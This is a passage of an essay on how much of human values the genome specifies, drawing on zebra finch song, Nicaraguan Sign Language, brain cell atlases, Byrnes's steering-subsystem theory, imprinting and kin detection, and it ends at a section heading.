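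A trait, including a value, can therefore appear in nearly everyone without being fully described in the genome. If almost all children grow up to care about something, the cause may be an innate drive, or a general way of learning combined with an experience that almost all children have. The conditional bound on description length does not distinguish between these causes, because it takes the environment as given.

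### Zebra finches without a tutor

Zebra finch song shows how this can work over several generations. Young males normally learn to sing by imitating adult males, and each settles on a fixed sequence of short syllables. Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, raised 17 males that heard no adult male sing while their song was developing. The birds lived with their mothers until day 29 after hatching, then alone until at least day 120. Their songs were abnormal, with irregular rhythms, noisy notes and syllables that were too long or stuttered.

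The researchers then used isolated birds as tutors. They placed each of 13 young males in a soundproof chamber with an unrelated isolate. The pupils generally copied all of their tutor's syllables and invented none, but they corrected the strangest features. They reproduced syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened the longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced its share to between 20 and 30 percent. There were no females in the chambers, so the pupils can't have been adjusting their songs to please them.

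Some of the pupils then became tutors, in chains of two to five generations. Fehér and colleagues combined many acoustic measurements into a score for each aspect of song. The average scores moved steadily toward those of 52 normally raised birds, whose song biologists call wild-type.

| Aspect of song | Isolates | First pupils | Later pupils | Normally raised birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral features, such as changes in pitch | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
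| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

The return was incomplete. In the later generations, which included only eight birds, the spectral features were statistically indistinguishable from normal, but the length of sounds was not, and rhythm had moved less than halfway back to normal. A similar change occurred in a small colony descended from one isolated male and three females.

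In *Zebra finches go wild!*, Diez and MacDougall-Shackleton (2020) repeated the test with new lineages. Many features of the song reached the wild type within two generations, but lineages that began with the song of a different species took longer.

A simple model explains why song returns to a typical form instead of drifting. Let *Pₙ* be the score of a song in generation *n*. In a simplified version of the model that Fehér and colleagues use,

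*Pₙ₊₁* = *b* + *cPₙ* + random variation,

where *c* measures how closely a pupil's song follows its tutor's. The term *b* covers the bird's genes and any part of its surroundings that doesn't depend on the tutor. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, pupils copy without bias, and errors can build up indefinitely. If *c* is between 0 and 1, each generation multiplies the remaining distance from a stable value, *b*/(1 − *c*), by *c*. With *c* at 0.5, only an eighth of the original distance remains after three generations.

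Fehér and colleagues estimate *c* at 0.86 from their 13 first-generation pupils. With that value, 64 percent of the distance would remain after three generations, a much slower change than the one in the table. The model is therefore better at explaining why song settles down than at predicting how fast.

A finch raised in isolation cannot produce normal song, even though its genome is normal. Finches have a bias in how they copy songs, and normal song emerges over several generations as each learns from the last with that bias. Genes matter a great deal, but they don't store normal song in a form that an isolated bird could sing.

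The bias also leaves many details open. *Cultural evolution of birdsong in the laboratory* describes colonies whose founders all sang nearly the same song. Later generations' songs still resembled those of their founders, and colonies that started with different songs stayed different. *Machine learning reveals cryptic dialects that explain mate choice in a songbird* (2022) found distinct dialects in captive populations that had been separate for about 100 generations. When the researchers moved eggs between populations, they found that females tended to pair with males whose songs resembled those of the females' adolescent companions. Early company therefore affected these birds' preferences as well as their abilities.

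### A new language in Nicaragua

Fehér and colleagues compare their finches to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a language. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Many used home signs, gestures that a deaf person develops with their family, but no shared sign language emerged. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) describes how this changed after a school in Managua opened in 1977 with 25 deaf students. By 1983, that school and a vocational school together had more than 400. Teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. Meanwhile, the children gestured to each other on buses and in the school grounds, and their gestures developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

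Senghas and Coppola asked 24 signers to retell a short cartoon. They counted how often signers showed that related signs referred to the same person or thing by making them in the same location. People who joined the community after 1983 did this 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for those who joined earlier. The increase appeared only among people who joined by the age of ten. These children went beyond the language of the older signers they learned from.

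A later study, *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004), compared how signers and hearing Spanish speakers describe movements such as rolling down a hill. It included ten Spanish speakers and three groups of ten signers, who had joined the community at different times. The Spanish speakers' gestures always showed the rolling and the descent in one movement. The first group of signers used separate signs in sequence in 27 percent of their descriptions, the second group in 78 percent and the third in 73 percent. Separate signs are less like the event, but people can recombine them to describe new events.

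Like the finches, the children changed what they learned, and the changes accumulated as new learners arrived. The children also needed a community. Deaf Nicaraguans in earlier decades presumably had the same capacity for language, but most of them lived apart from one another and never developed a shared language.

But the children had no earlier Nicaraguan Sign Language to recover, and their learning biases did not determine all of its structure. Senghas and colleagues note that many mature sign languages do combine several meanings in a single movement. In *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024) found that later signers were more likely to spread information about an event over several verbs, but attribute such changes partly to social conditions. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes another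 new sign language, Cena, which arose in a single village where signers live in close contact. It suggests that this difference in setting could affect how people acquire the language.

Some widespread human norms might arise similarly, from shared learning biases and repeated transmission. But the evidence from finches and signers is about communication, and norms may develop differently. Even if they develop similarly, a description of the learners would let us predict only general features, not which signs Nicaraguans use or which norms a particular society has.

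### Developmental chance

The developmental noise that De Domenico describes can add an enormous amount of information to a brain without adding anything to the values people share.

In a toy model, each of 10¹¹ neurons has 10,000 neighbours and connects to a random 10 percent of them. Recording whether one possible connection exists takes 0.47 bits on average, so recording the whole brain takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes, even though the rule for building it fits in a sentence. A second brain built by the same rule would need its own 59 terabytes and would share only about a tenth of the first brain's connections. The two records would contain no information about human values that was not already in the rule.

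Real development is less random than this, but some chance events affect what a person wants. For example, a slight difference in early wiring might make one identical twin more timid than the other. A description of that twin's values should include the added timidity but needn't list every event that caused it. If chance sets a person's timidity at one of 1,000 equally likely levels, specifying the level takes about ten bits, even if trillions of molecular collisions contributed.

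Chance events in one person's development are largely independent of those in another's, so they can help explain why people differ, but not why nearly everyone is attached to family or dislikes pain. Shared values must come from things people have in common, such as their genes, expected experience and the culture they pass on.

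## How much of the genome specifies drives and rewards

The 60 to 85 megabytes of constrained DNA help build the liver and immune system as well as the brain, and much of the DNA that builds the brain may have little to do with what a person wants. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory about where in the brain the genome's instructions about motivation take effect. If he is right, innate drives may account for a very small share of the genome.

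### Steering and learning

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that its early outputs are as useless as those of an untrained neural network. The genome supplies its learning rules, its rough layout and settings such as how fast it learns. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and reflexes and computes the rewards that train the rest of the brain. The hypothalamus is about four cubic centimetres, or 0.3 percent of a human brain.

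Byrnes puts the drives there because the genome can only wire a reaction to neurons whose role is predictable. For example, mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it is often a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do it. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, develops more predictably, so the genome can connect a detector there directly to the circuit for running away.

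Rewards need innate circuitry too. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, an extract from an essay by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, relays an argument by Andrew Barto, who helped develop reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. A steak is rewarding only because circuits in the brain assign value to its fat, salt and warmth, and the genome has to specify those circuits. Animals can learn to value other things, such as money, only by building on these primary rewards. A squirrel and a person may therefore have similar learning algorithms in the cortex but want different things, because their steering subsystems reward different things.

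On this view, most of the genome's information about values concerns the steering subsystem. Some of it may concern the learning subsystem, since a setting such as how strongly a child learns from punishment could affect what the adult cares about.

### Evidence from cell atlases

In 2023 a network of laboratories completed the first cell map of an entire mammalian brain, that of an adult mouse. They identified more than 5,300 cell types, based on which genes were active in 32 million cells (Siegel, 2023, *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain*).

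Most of a mouse's neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but most of its neuron types are elsewhere. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review the mouse atlases and report that neuron types are most diverse in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Areas of the cortex largely share the same cell types in slightly different proportions, whereas most of the small cell clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be more diverse, and one influential estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types. In The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*, the neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng recalls that the researchers had assumed other parts of the brain would resemble the cortex.

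Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law,

*T* = *kNᵃ*,

where *N* is the number of neurons in a region, *T* is the number of neuron types and *k* is a constant. They describe the growth as sublinear in the learning subsystem (*a* below 1) and superlinear in the steering subsystem (*a* above 1). To see how much this matters, suppose that *a* is 0.2 in one subsystem and 1.2 in the other. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have 1.6 times as many types in the first and 16 times as many in the second.

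Chen and Macosko explain the contrast between the cortex and the brainstem by the work each does. A cortex can store more if it has more copies of the same module, much as an engineer can enlarge an artificial network by adding layers with hardly any new code. This may be how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years. But the brainstem needs a new circuit for each new job. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. They compare such circuits to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that handles arbitrary rules one by one, as tax software does.

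The number of neuron types can't grow superlinearly with the number of neurons indefinitely, because every type needs at least one neuron. The plotted data compare regions within the mouse brain, so they aren't direct evidence of how either subsystem grew as brains evolved.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a drive might seem too abstract to need its own kind of cell. Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, replied that innate wiring depends on cells recognising one another by their surface molecules. Neurons with identical markers would all follow the same wiring rule. That is good enough for a cortex, where learning can later give identical neurons different jobs, but not for a reflex that has to work the first time.

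Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their paper is not an independent test of the theory. The uneven distribution of cell types is stronger evidence because it surprised the people who measured it.

### Cells for thirst, itch and loneliness

By switching on particular neurons, researchers have linked some cell groups to particular drives. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which stimulating specific groups produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. A laboratory at Caltech found different hypothalamic neurons that help control mating.

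The evidence in people is less precise. Doctors have used electrodes to stimulate the midbrain or hypothalamus of some patients, who then felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous. These are case reports, and an electrode activates many kinds of cell at once.

Even a precise experiment shows only that a group of cells can trigger a drive. Many other cells may help determine when an animal gets thirsty and what it does about it.

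### Guesses in lines of code

Patel suggests that the whole set of innate rewards could be quite short. He says a reward function can be a single line of Python code, so evolution might have needed only "a thousand lines like this".

Byrnes has made a similar guess about the hypothalamus, leaving out the brainstem. He thinks that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the hypothalamus would be "maybe a few thousand lines long". He says his confidence is low, but he is sure that the answer isn't millions.

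Byrnes describes one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that promotes eating. A hormone from an empty stomach excites these neurons, while hormones from body fat and from a recently fed gut inhibit them. When active, they signal to the brainstem that the animal is undernourished. They also raise its tolerance for pain, probably reduce the energy it uses for things like producing heat, suppress the signal for fullness and make food a higher priority than reproduction. That comes to about eight rules. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus has dozens of such groups, and perhaps hundreds. With eight rules each, 100 to 300 groups would have 800 to 2,400 rules in total. This is roughly consistent with his guess, but his list of rules for the hunger neurons is incomplete, and other groups may be simpler or more complicated.

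Another way to gauge the size is to count the signals the steering subsystem sends. According to Marblestone's essay, Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds to thousands of them, each with a learned predictor that helps connect it to concepts the genome could not specify in advance. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate teaching signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

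None of these is an amount of DNA. When Patel asked how many bases it takes to specify the steering subsystem, Marblestone said he didn't know. He suggested finding the genes that distinguish one steering cell type from another and adding up the space they occupy. He added that much of the genome is needed just to have a working cell, which people have in common with yeast.

### From lines to kilobytes

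The table converts some of these guesses into bytes. The figures are illustrative, and the assumptions in the middle column are round numbers rather than measurements. The third row uses a study by Larry Swanson's group that divided each side of the rat hypothalamus into 65 regions and recorded which regions connect to which.

| What the description lists | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines of reward code (Patel) | 40 one-byte characters per line | 40 kilobytes |
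| 3,000 lines of pseudocode (Byrnes) | 40 one-byte characters per line | 120 kilobytes |
| Connections among 130 regions of the hypothalamus | One bit for each of 16,770 possible connections | 2 kilobytes |
| Wiring rules for 5,300 cell types | 20 target types each, about 20 bits per rule | 270 kilobytes |
| Any pattern of connections among 5,300 cell types | One bit for each ordered pair of types | 3.5 megabytes |

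In the fourth row, identifying one type out of 5,300 takes about 12 bits, and the other eight bits describe the connection's strength and probability. That row and the last one include the learning subsystem's cell types, so they cover more than drives. Even so, the largest figure is about 4 to 6 percent of the constrained DNA, and the others are below half a percent.

But the drives could take more information to specify than these figures suggest, because all of the figures leave things out. The line of pseudocode "reduce sex drive" is short because it assumes the sex drive is already defined. A full description would have to explain what that drive responds to and what it makes the animal do. The wiring rules likewise assume that the cell types already exist.

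DNA is also less compact than Python. The hormone oxytocin is a chain of nine amino acids, which 27 bases could encode, but cells make it as part of a much longer protein and then cut it out. If the genome needed 100 times as many bytes as the code, Patel's thousand lines would take up 4 megabytes and Byrnes's 3,000 lines would take up 12. The drives would still fit comfortably in the constrained DNA, but would no longer be a negligible part of it.

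### Burrows and pair bonds

Genetics offers a more direct way to study innate behavior. The deer mice whose pups dig like their biological parents belong to a group of species that can interbreed in the laboratory. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed oldfield mice, which dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, with a species that digs a short burrow without an escape tunnel. They found three regions of the genome that affected entrance tunnel length and one that affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel.

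The cross could only detect differences between the two species, so the four regions of DNA can't be taken as the complete instructions for a burrow. Both species dig, and whatever DNA they share for digging was the same in every mouse. Similarly, two versions of a long program may differ by four lines, but those lines specify one version only if you already have the other. The regions are also much larger than single letters of DNA, and each can include many genes.

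This result suggests that evolution can adjust parts of a complex behavior separately. If human drives are similar, a few genetic changes could strengthen or weaken one drive without rebuilding it.

Experiments on prairie voles give reason not to equate a drive with a gene. These small rodents form pair bonds, which *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes as long-term attachments involving a preference for the partner's company, aggression toward strangers and distress at separation. Researchers test for a bond by checking whether a vole prefers its partner to a stranger.

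Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to produce prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor, and both males and females still formed pair bonds. Decades of earlier evidence had linked pair bonding to oxytocin. In experiments reviewed in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, oxytocin infusions led females to prefer a partner, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented the preference from forming. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, by researchers who helped to make such voles, calls the 2023 finding surprising and concludes that pair bonding doesn't require the receptor's gene.

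One possible explanation is that another signal can also support bonding. Drugs that block a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, can prevent bonding in males. Another is canalization, since an embryo that lacks the receptor has time to compensate as it develops, while an adult given a drug does not. In either case, removing one gene at a time would undercount the genes that contribute to bonding. If two genes can each support a bond, removing either one alone has no effect, so neither would be counted.

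### Why cell types are not bits

The simplest objection to measuring innate information by counting cell types is that researchers have reported fewer types in humans than in mice, yet few people would conclude that mice have more complex motives. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports more than 3,300 types in the human brain. That atlas relied on about 100 tissue samples, and the total depends on how thoroughly researchers sample a brain and how finely they divide cells into types. The Allen Institute's *Study maps all the types of neurons across two major structures* (2021) describes gradients of cell types in the mouse cortex and hippocampus, so the number of types there depends partly on where researchers set the boundaries.

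A short description may also be enough to specify many types of neuron. A University of Michigan team led by E. Josie Clowney groups the neurons behind fruit fly instincts by their shared structure and by two sets of regulatory genes. If each type combined one of 50 options from the first set with one of 100 from the second, 150 options would yield 5,000 types. Counting types can also understate how much must be specified, since the hunger neurons are a single group but follow at least eight rules.

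Having many types of neurons isn't specific to motivation either. The retina has dozens of types, which process images rather than produce rewards. Many of the brainstem's types presumably serve breathing, swallowing and other reflexes, which aren't values.

These objections rule out any direct conversion from cell types to kilobytes, but the contrast between regions can still hold. The mouse atlases applied the same methods to the cortex and the hypothalamus, so a flaw in the definition of a type could create such a large gap only if it affected the two regions very differently. The atlases therefore support Byrnes's claim about where the genome specifies wiring in the most detail, although they don't show how many bits that wiring takes.

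Because many genes work in several organs, Marblestone's proposal to add up the DNA behind steering cell types would include DNA that the cortex or the gut also uses. Another measure is how many extra bits it would take to describe the drives, given a full description of the rest of the body. That number could be much smaller than the DNA involved, because the description of the body would already include the shared genes. Reuse also limits how finely evolution can tune a drive. A mutation that makes one group of neurons more active may have side effects in several others, and selection acts on the combined effect.

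### Disputes about the division

Byrnes's division resembles the old "triune brain" theory, in which newer mammalian layers evolved on top of a primitive reptilian core. Biologists reject that history. *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2018), an interview with the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, notes that the hypothalamus is older than the first animals with a left and a right side, which makes it far older than reptiles. Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong, and Chen and Macosko reply that their own distinction is based on computation, not age. The earliest vertebrates already had both subsystems, and even fruit flies have a learning centre. Chen and Macosko also count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, so the steering subsystem is not limited to "base" urges.

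A more serious difficulty is that the learning and steering subsystems don't separate cleanly. Steering circuits change with puberty, body fat and social dominance, though Chen and Macosko compare this to a program updating its variables, unlike the open-ended learning of the cortex. The boundary is also uncertain. Chen and Macosko include the pallidum in the steering subsystem, while Byrnes usually names just the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko also list the thalamus among the most diverse regions but not among the steering regions. Byrnes grants that when a connection runs from the cortex to the brainstem, assigning it to one subsystem can be somewhat arbitrary.

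Some neuroscientists would also question whether a cell's genetic type determines what it does. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* explains that many neurons respond to several things depending on context. But its examples include cells in the hippocampus, which is part of the learning subsystem, where Byrnes would expect a neuron's role to depend on experience.

Whether the brain has a reward function at all is controversial, as Byrnes acknowledges in the discussion under *We need a field of reward function design*. He attributes much of the disagreement to how broadly people define reinforcement learning. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from validated. If the cortex contains much innate content about what to want, estimates based on the hypothalamus and brainstem will be too low.

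## How innate drives become attached to learned concepts

Thirst can rely on brain cells that respond to how salty the blood is, and the genome can specify the wiring from those cells to the circuits that make an animal drink. People also care about friends, reputation and death, which no sense organ detects. Neurons come to represent these ideas through learning, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. If an innate drive affects how people feel about a friend, something has to connect the drive to the neurons that represent the friend after learning has taken place.

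Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called it "really mysterious" how evolution attaches desires to learned concepts, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make people want food with a certain smell, because a smell is a chemical. He finds it harder to explain how evolution could make people want good standing with others, because working out one's standing takes a large part of the brain. He had wondered whether the genome might specify a location in the cortex and make people care about whatever that location represents. He gave up the idea because some children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

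### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome cannot directly attach innate drives to learned concepts. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which parts of the network will hold it, so the engineer can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. The same problem applies to the genome if the cortex starts out with largely random connections, as Turner thinks it probably does.

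He therefore thinks the genome can't wire in a reaction to thoughts about death, family, status, seeking power or being cheated. It could wire in a detector for cute faces, because cells in the retina have predictable positions. Most human values and biases would then have to develop from fairly simple innate circuits, such as those that produce rewards and those that control the settings of the learning process.

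Turner argues that innate circuits don't find learned concepts, such as the idea of a person, by their positions relative to one another. The cortex of someone born blind has a very different layout, so a circuit that relied on position would connect to the wrong place, yet blind people still care about others. One reader objected that a different layout might leave the relevant circuit intact, since neuroscientists know so little about how the layout relates to what the brain computes.

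The essay ends with a trilemma, in which at least one of these statements must be true:

- The genome gets around the problem, and people could get around it for AI too.
- The genome gets around the problem by a method that people can't copy for AI.
- The genome can't refer directly to most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner argues that the genome can't refer to most learned concepts. He first put the chance that it can refer to several of them at about 4 percent, raised this to 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

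### Whether "inaccessible" is too strong

Several readers thought Turner had overstated the case. One pointed out that what he calls a roundabout method may look like direct specification to someone else. Another suggested that the genome could pick out a concept by example. It could encode a few crude images of trees, and the finished brain could then search for the neuron that responded most strongly to all of them. The images would only have to distinguish trees from the other things a person has concepts for, so they could leave out most detail. The genome might even pick out death this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops other creatures from acting.

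Turner thought such schemes were unlikely to work, partly because those clues are abstract too. Another reader doubted that a fear of death needs an innate explanation. Adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, and anyone who wants other things can work out that dying would stop them from having those things.

Another objection starts from the fact that animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex receives signals from these older circuits as feelings in the body, and learns to predict those feelings along with everything else. Thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon can then set off the old fear response, even though the genome contains nothing about weapons. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism lets the genome influence abstract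 ideas.

None of these objections shows that the genome can store a concept's location. But the genome may not need to, if it can specify a test that the right neurons will pass once they have learned the concept.

### From a crude detector to a concept

Byrnes proposes a mechanism of this kind in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), based on a division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. For example, a woman becomes nervous when someone tells her there is a spider behind her. She sees nothing spider-like, so an innate visual detector can't be triggering her reaction.

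The mechanism starts when a person sees a real spider. A circuit in the brainstem responds to a simple pattern of blobs and movement and triggers a jolt of arousal. The circuit is crude, so it responds to centipedes and harmless spiders and misses a venomous spider that sits still and looks unusual.

The reaction also pulls her eyes and attention to the spider. Byrnes thinks this matters because she might have been daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If the daydream continued, her brain would learn to associate Swift with the jolt.

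Meanwhile, a small group of neurons, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to anticipate the reaction. Byrnes calls such a group a short-term predictor or "thought assessor". It receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, including those that represent spiders, and the brainstem's actual reaction serves as the correct answer. A simple textbook version of such a learner is

*p* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, with each *wᵢ* changing by *η*(*s* − *p*)*xᵢ*,

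where *xᵢ* is the activity of one cortical input, *wᵢ* is the strength of its connection, *p* is the prediction, *s* is the brainstem's reaction and *η* is the learning rate. Suppose that *η* is 0.5, the reaction has strength 1 and only the "spider" input is active. After three encounters, the strength of that connection rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Inputs that are often active without a reaction, such as the one for "kitchen", end up with little influence.

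Finally, the predictor's output can trigger the reaction on its own. The word "spider" activates the woman's concept of a spider, the predictor responds almost as strongly as it would to a real one, and she feels the jolt. Byrnes suggests that the learning rate falls to zero while she is only imagining something. Otherwise, every harmless thought about spiders would weaken the connection.

The genome has to specify the detector, the connection between the predictor and the brainstem, and the learning rule. It doesn't have to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor learns which neurons are useful for making its predictions.

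Byrnes extends the idea to friendship and status, though he is less sure of the details. He suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people briefly turn attention away from the state of one's own body. A predictor that learned to anticipate one's own pleasure then responds to the pleasure the other person seems to feel. This is rewarding if other circuits have marked that person as a friend, and unpleasant if they have marked them as an enemy.

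The same circuit could make people want others to admire them, even though no part of it contains a concept of reputation. Eye contact strongly activates the detectors and tends to happen when the other person is thinking about you, so the circuit would often reward signs that someone is pleased with you in particular.

### What supports the proposal

The mechanism as a whole is untested. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he describes his circuits for particular social drives as oversimplified at best. He isn't certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus, and can only guess where the signal for "thinking of a person" might be. He suggests finding an innate face detector, following its outgoing connections, and studying each place they lead. Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes had essentially answered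 Sutskever's question, but called the theory very speculative and said it was hard to name the next experiment.

There is evidence for some parts of Byrnes's theory. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, points to young songbirds practising a song they have memorised from an adult. Their dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When a male sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. A reward signal can therefore depend on something the animal has learned, as the theory requires. These findings don't show how the brain first picks out the right memory.

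Marblestone also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that uses a crude cue to learn a more abstract concept. The model starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. It learns what hands look like from those events, then uses hands to learn where people are looking, assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. The model shows that a chain of simple cues could be enough to learn such a concept, but it doesn't show that infants' brains use one.

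### Imprinting in chicks

Newly hatched chicks and goslings provide a better test, because experimenters can control what they see. In filial imprinting, a young bird learns the appearance of a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and then stays close to it. Byrnes explains this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* with a predictor dedicated to recognizing the mother. During a critical period, 13 to 16 hours after hatching in goslings, a crude detector trains the predictor to classify whatever is in view as the mother. Then the learning rate drops to zero, so the predictor keeps what it has learned. Goslings separated from their mothers will imprint on boots and boxes, so the detector can't be very selective.

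*Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists several features that attract chicks before they have learned anything, including the colour red, objects that move by themselves, and patterns that resemble a face. Hens are more likely to have these features than most other things a chick might see.

Chicks can learn far finer detail. After four 50-minute periods with a lifelike model hen, chicks could tell it from another model with similar plumage (McCabe, 2026, *Filial Imprinting*). Fifteen minutes with a simpler object, such as a rotating red box or a blue cylinder, produced a preference for it that lasted at least two days. Chicks also go through a phase of preferring objects slightly different from the familiar one, which may help them learn how their mother looks from other angles and in other light.

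The imprinting memory appears to be in a part of the forebrain called the IMM. Chicks don't imprint if researchers remove the IMM beforehand. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at one of two rates, and the chicks later approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

The detector is separate from this memory. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that chicks still prefer face-like objects after damage to the IMM. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports the opposite effect. Chicks exposed to valproic acid in the egg lost some of their innate social preferences but imprinted on artificial objects as well as untreated chicks did. These results are good evidence for the kind of two-part system Byrnes describes.

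Byrnes's claims about where these parts are in the brain are less certain. He proposes that the detector is in the optic tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus. But researchers found no significant difference in tectum activity between chicks that preferred a model fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled version of it. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that a region of the amygdala responded to a natural-looking social object in chicks with no visual experience. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so an innate response there is hard to reconcile with his proposal unless the region receives its signal from a detector elsewhere.

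### Which bits come from where

An imprinted chick's preference is a good case for counting bits because the genome and the surroundings supply such different things. In the table, the rule takes 50 wiring instructions of 20 bits each, and the mother's appearance takes as much space as a small, compressed picture. Both sizes are assumptions. The rule's size excludes the eyes and the general ability to remember, which a chick needs for other purposes.

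| Part of the preference | Where it comes from | Illustrative size |
|---|---|---|
| When to learn, what kind of object to learn about, and the urge to stay near it | Genome | 1,000 bits |
| What this particular hen looks like | The hen, through the chick's eyes | 80,000 bits |

A reader with a full record of what the chick saw needs only the 1,000 bits of the rule to work out its preference. Without that record, a reader who has the genome needs the other 80,000 bits. Someone who has already seen every hen in a population of a million could identify the right one with 20 bits.

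If an experimenter replaces the hen with a red box, a chick with the same genome becomes attached to the box instead. The chick's DNA contains no information about the box's shape, so the chick must have learned it from experience.

A hen's looks depend partly on her genes, and she passes half of her DNA to her chick, so in principle someone could work out something about her plumage from the chick's genome. The chick can't do this and has to learn what she looks like by seeing her.

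The innate preferences also affect the learning itself. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained chicks with either a rotating stuffed fowl or a rotating red box. The chicks approached the fowl more during training, but a gene associated with changes in neural connections was more active in those that imprinted on the box. Perhaps a box requires more learning because it matches fewer of the chick's innate expectations. The gene's activity is only a rough sign of learning and can't be converted into bits of information.

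### Snakes and siblings

Rhesus monkeys learn which things to fear partly by watching one another. In 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka reported experiments with laboratory-raised monkeys, which had no fear of snakes. They edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

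Cook and Mineka tested whether the monkeys simply paid more attention to snakes, whatever they were learning, by using the snake and flower images as signals in a task with food rewards. The monkeys learned equally quickly with both, so the bias seems to be specific to fear.

Here the genome makes monkeys ready to connect snake-like shapes with fear, and they learn from other monkeys that snakes are dangerous. What they learn may amount to a single bit of information. It is useful for this to be learned rather than innate, because an animal that lives where snakes are harmless would waste effort by avoiding them.

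Human kin detection uses a different kind of clue, the circumstances in which siblings usually meet, because the genome can't contain a picture of a future brother or sister. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) asked several hundred people how much they helped their siblings and how they felt about sibling incest. Older siblings usually see their mother caring for the new baby. Among people who had seen this, the number of years they had lived with the sibling made little difference to either answer. Younger siblings can't have seen the older one's infancy, and their helpfulness and aversion to incest both increased with the years they had lived together as children.

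The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck suggested in 1891 that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. The best-known evidence comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. The adopted wives also differed in other ways, such as their families' standing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of growing up together. Something similar happens in birds, however. McCabe reports that Japanese quail prefer their first cousins to the birds they grew up with.

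The rule for recognising siblings seems to depend on another learned concept, since a child has to know who its mother is before it can notice her caring for a baby. An earlier attachment to the mother could supply that concept, much as hands help to identify gaze in Ullman's model. The information about who is a sibling comes from the child's own life, and in a band of 30 people it takes at most 30 bits, one for each person. But in unusual circumstances the rule gives the wrong answer, as it did for the couples in Taiwan.

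### Two readings of the same bits

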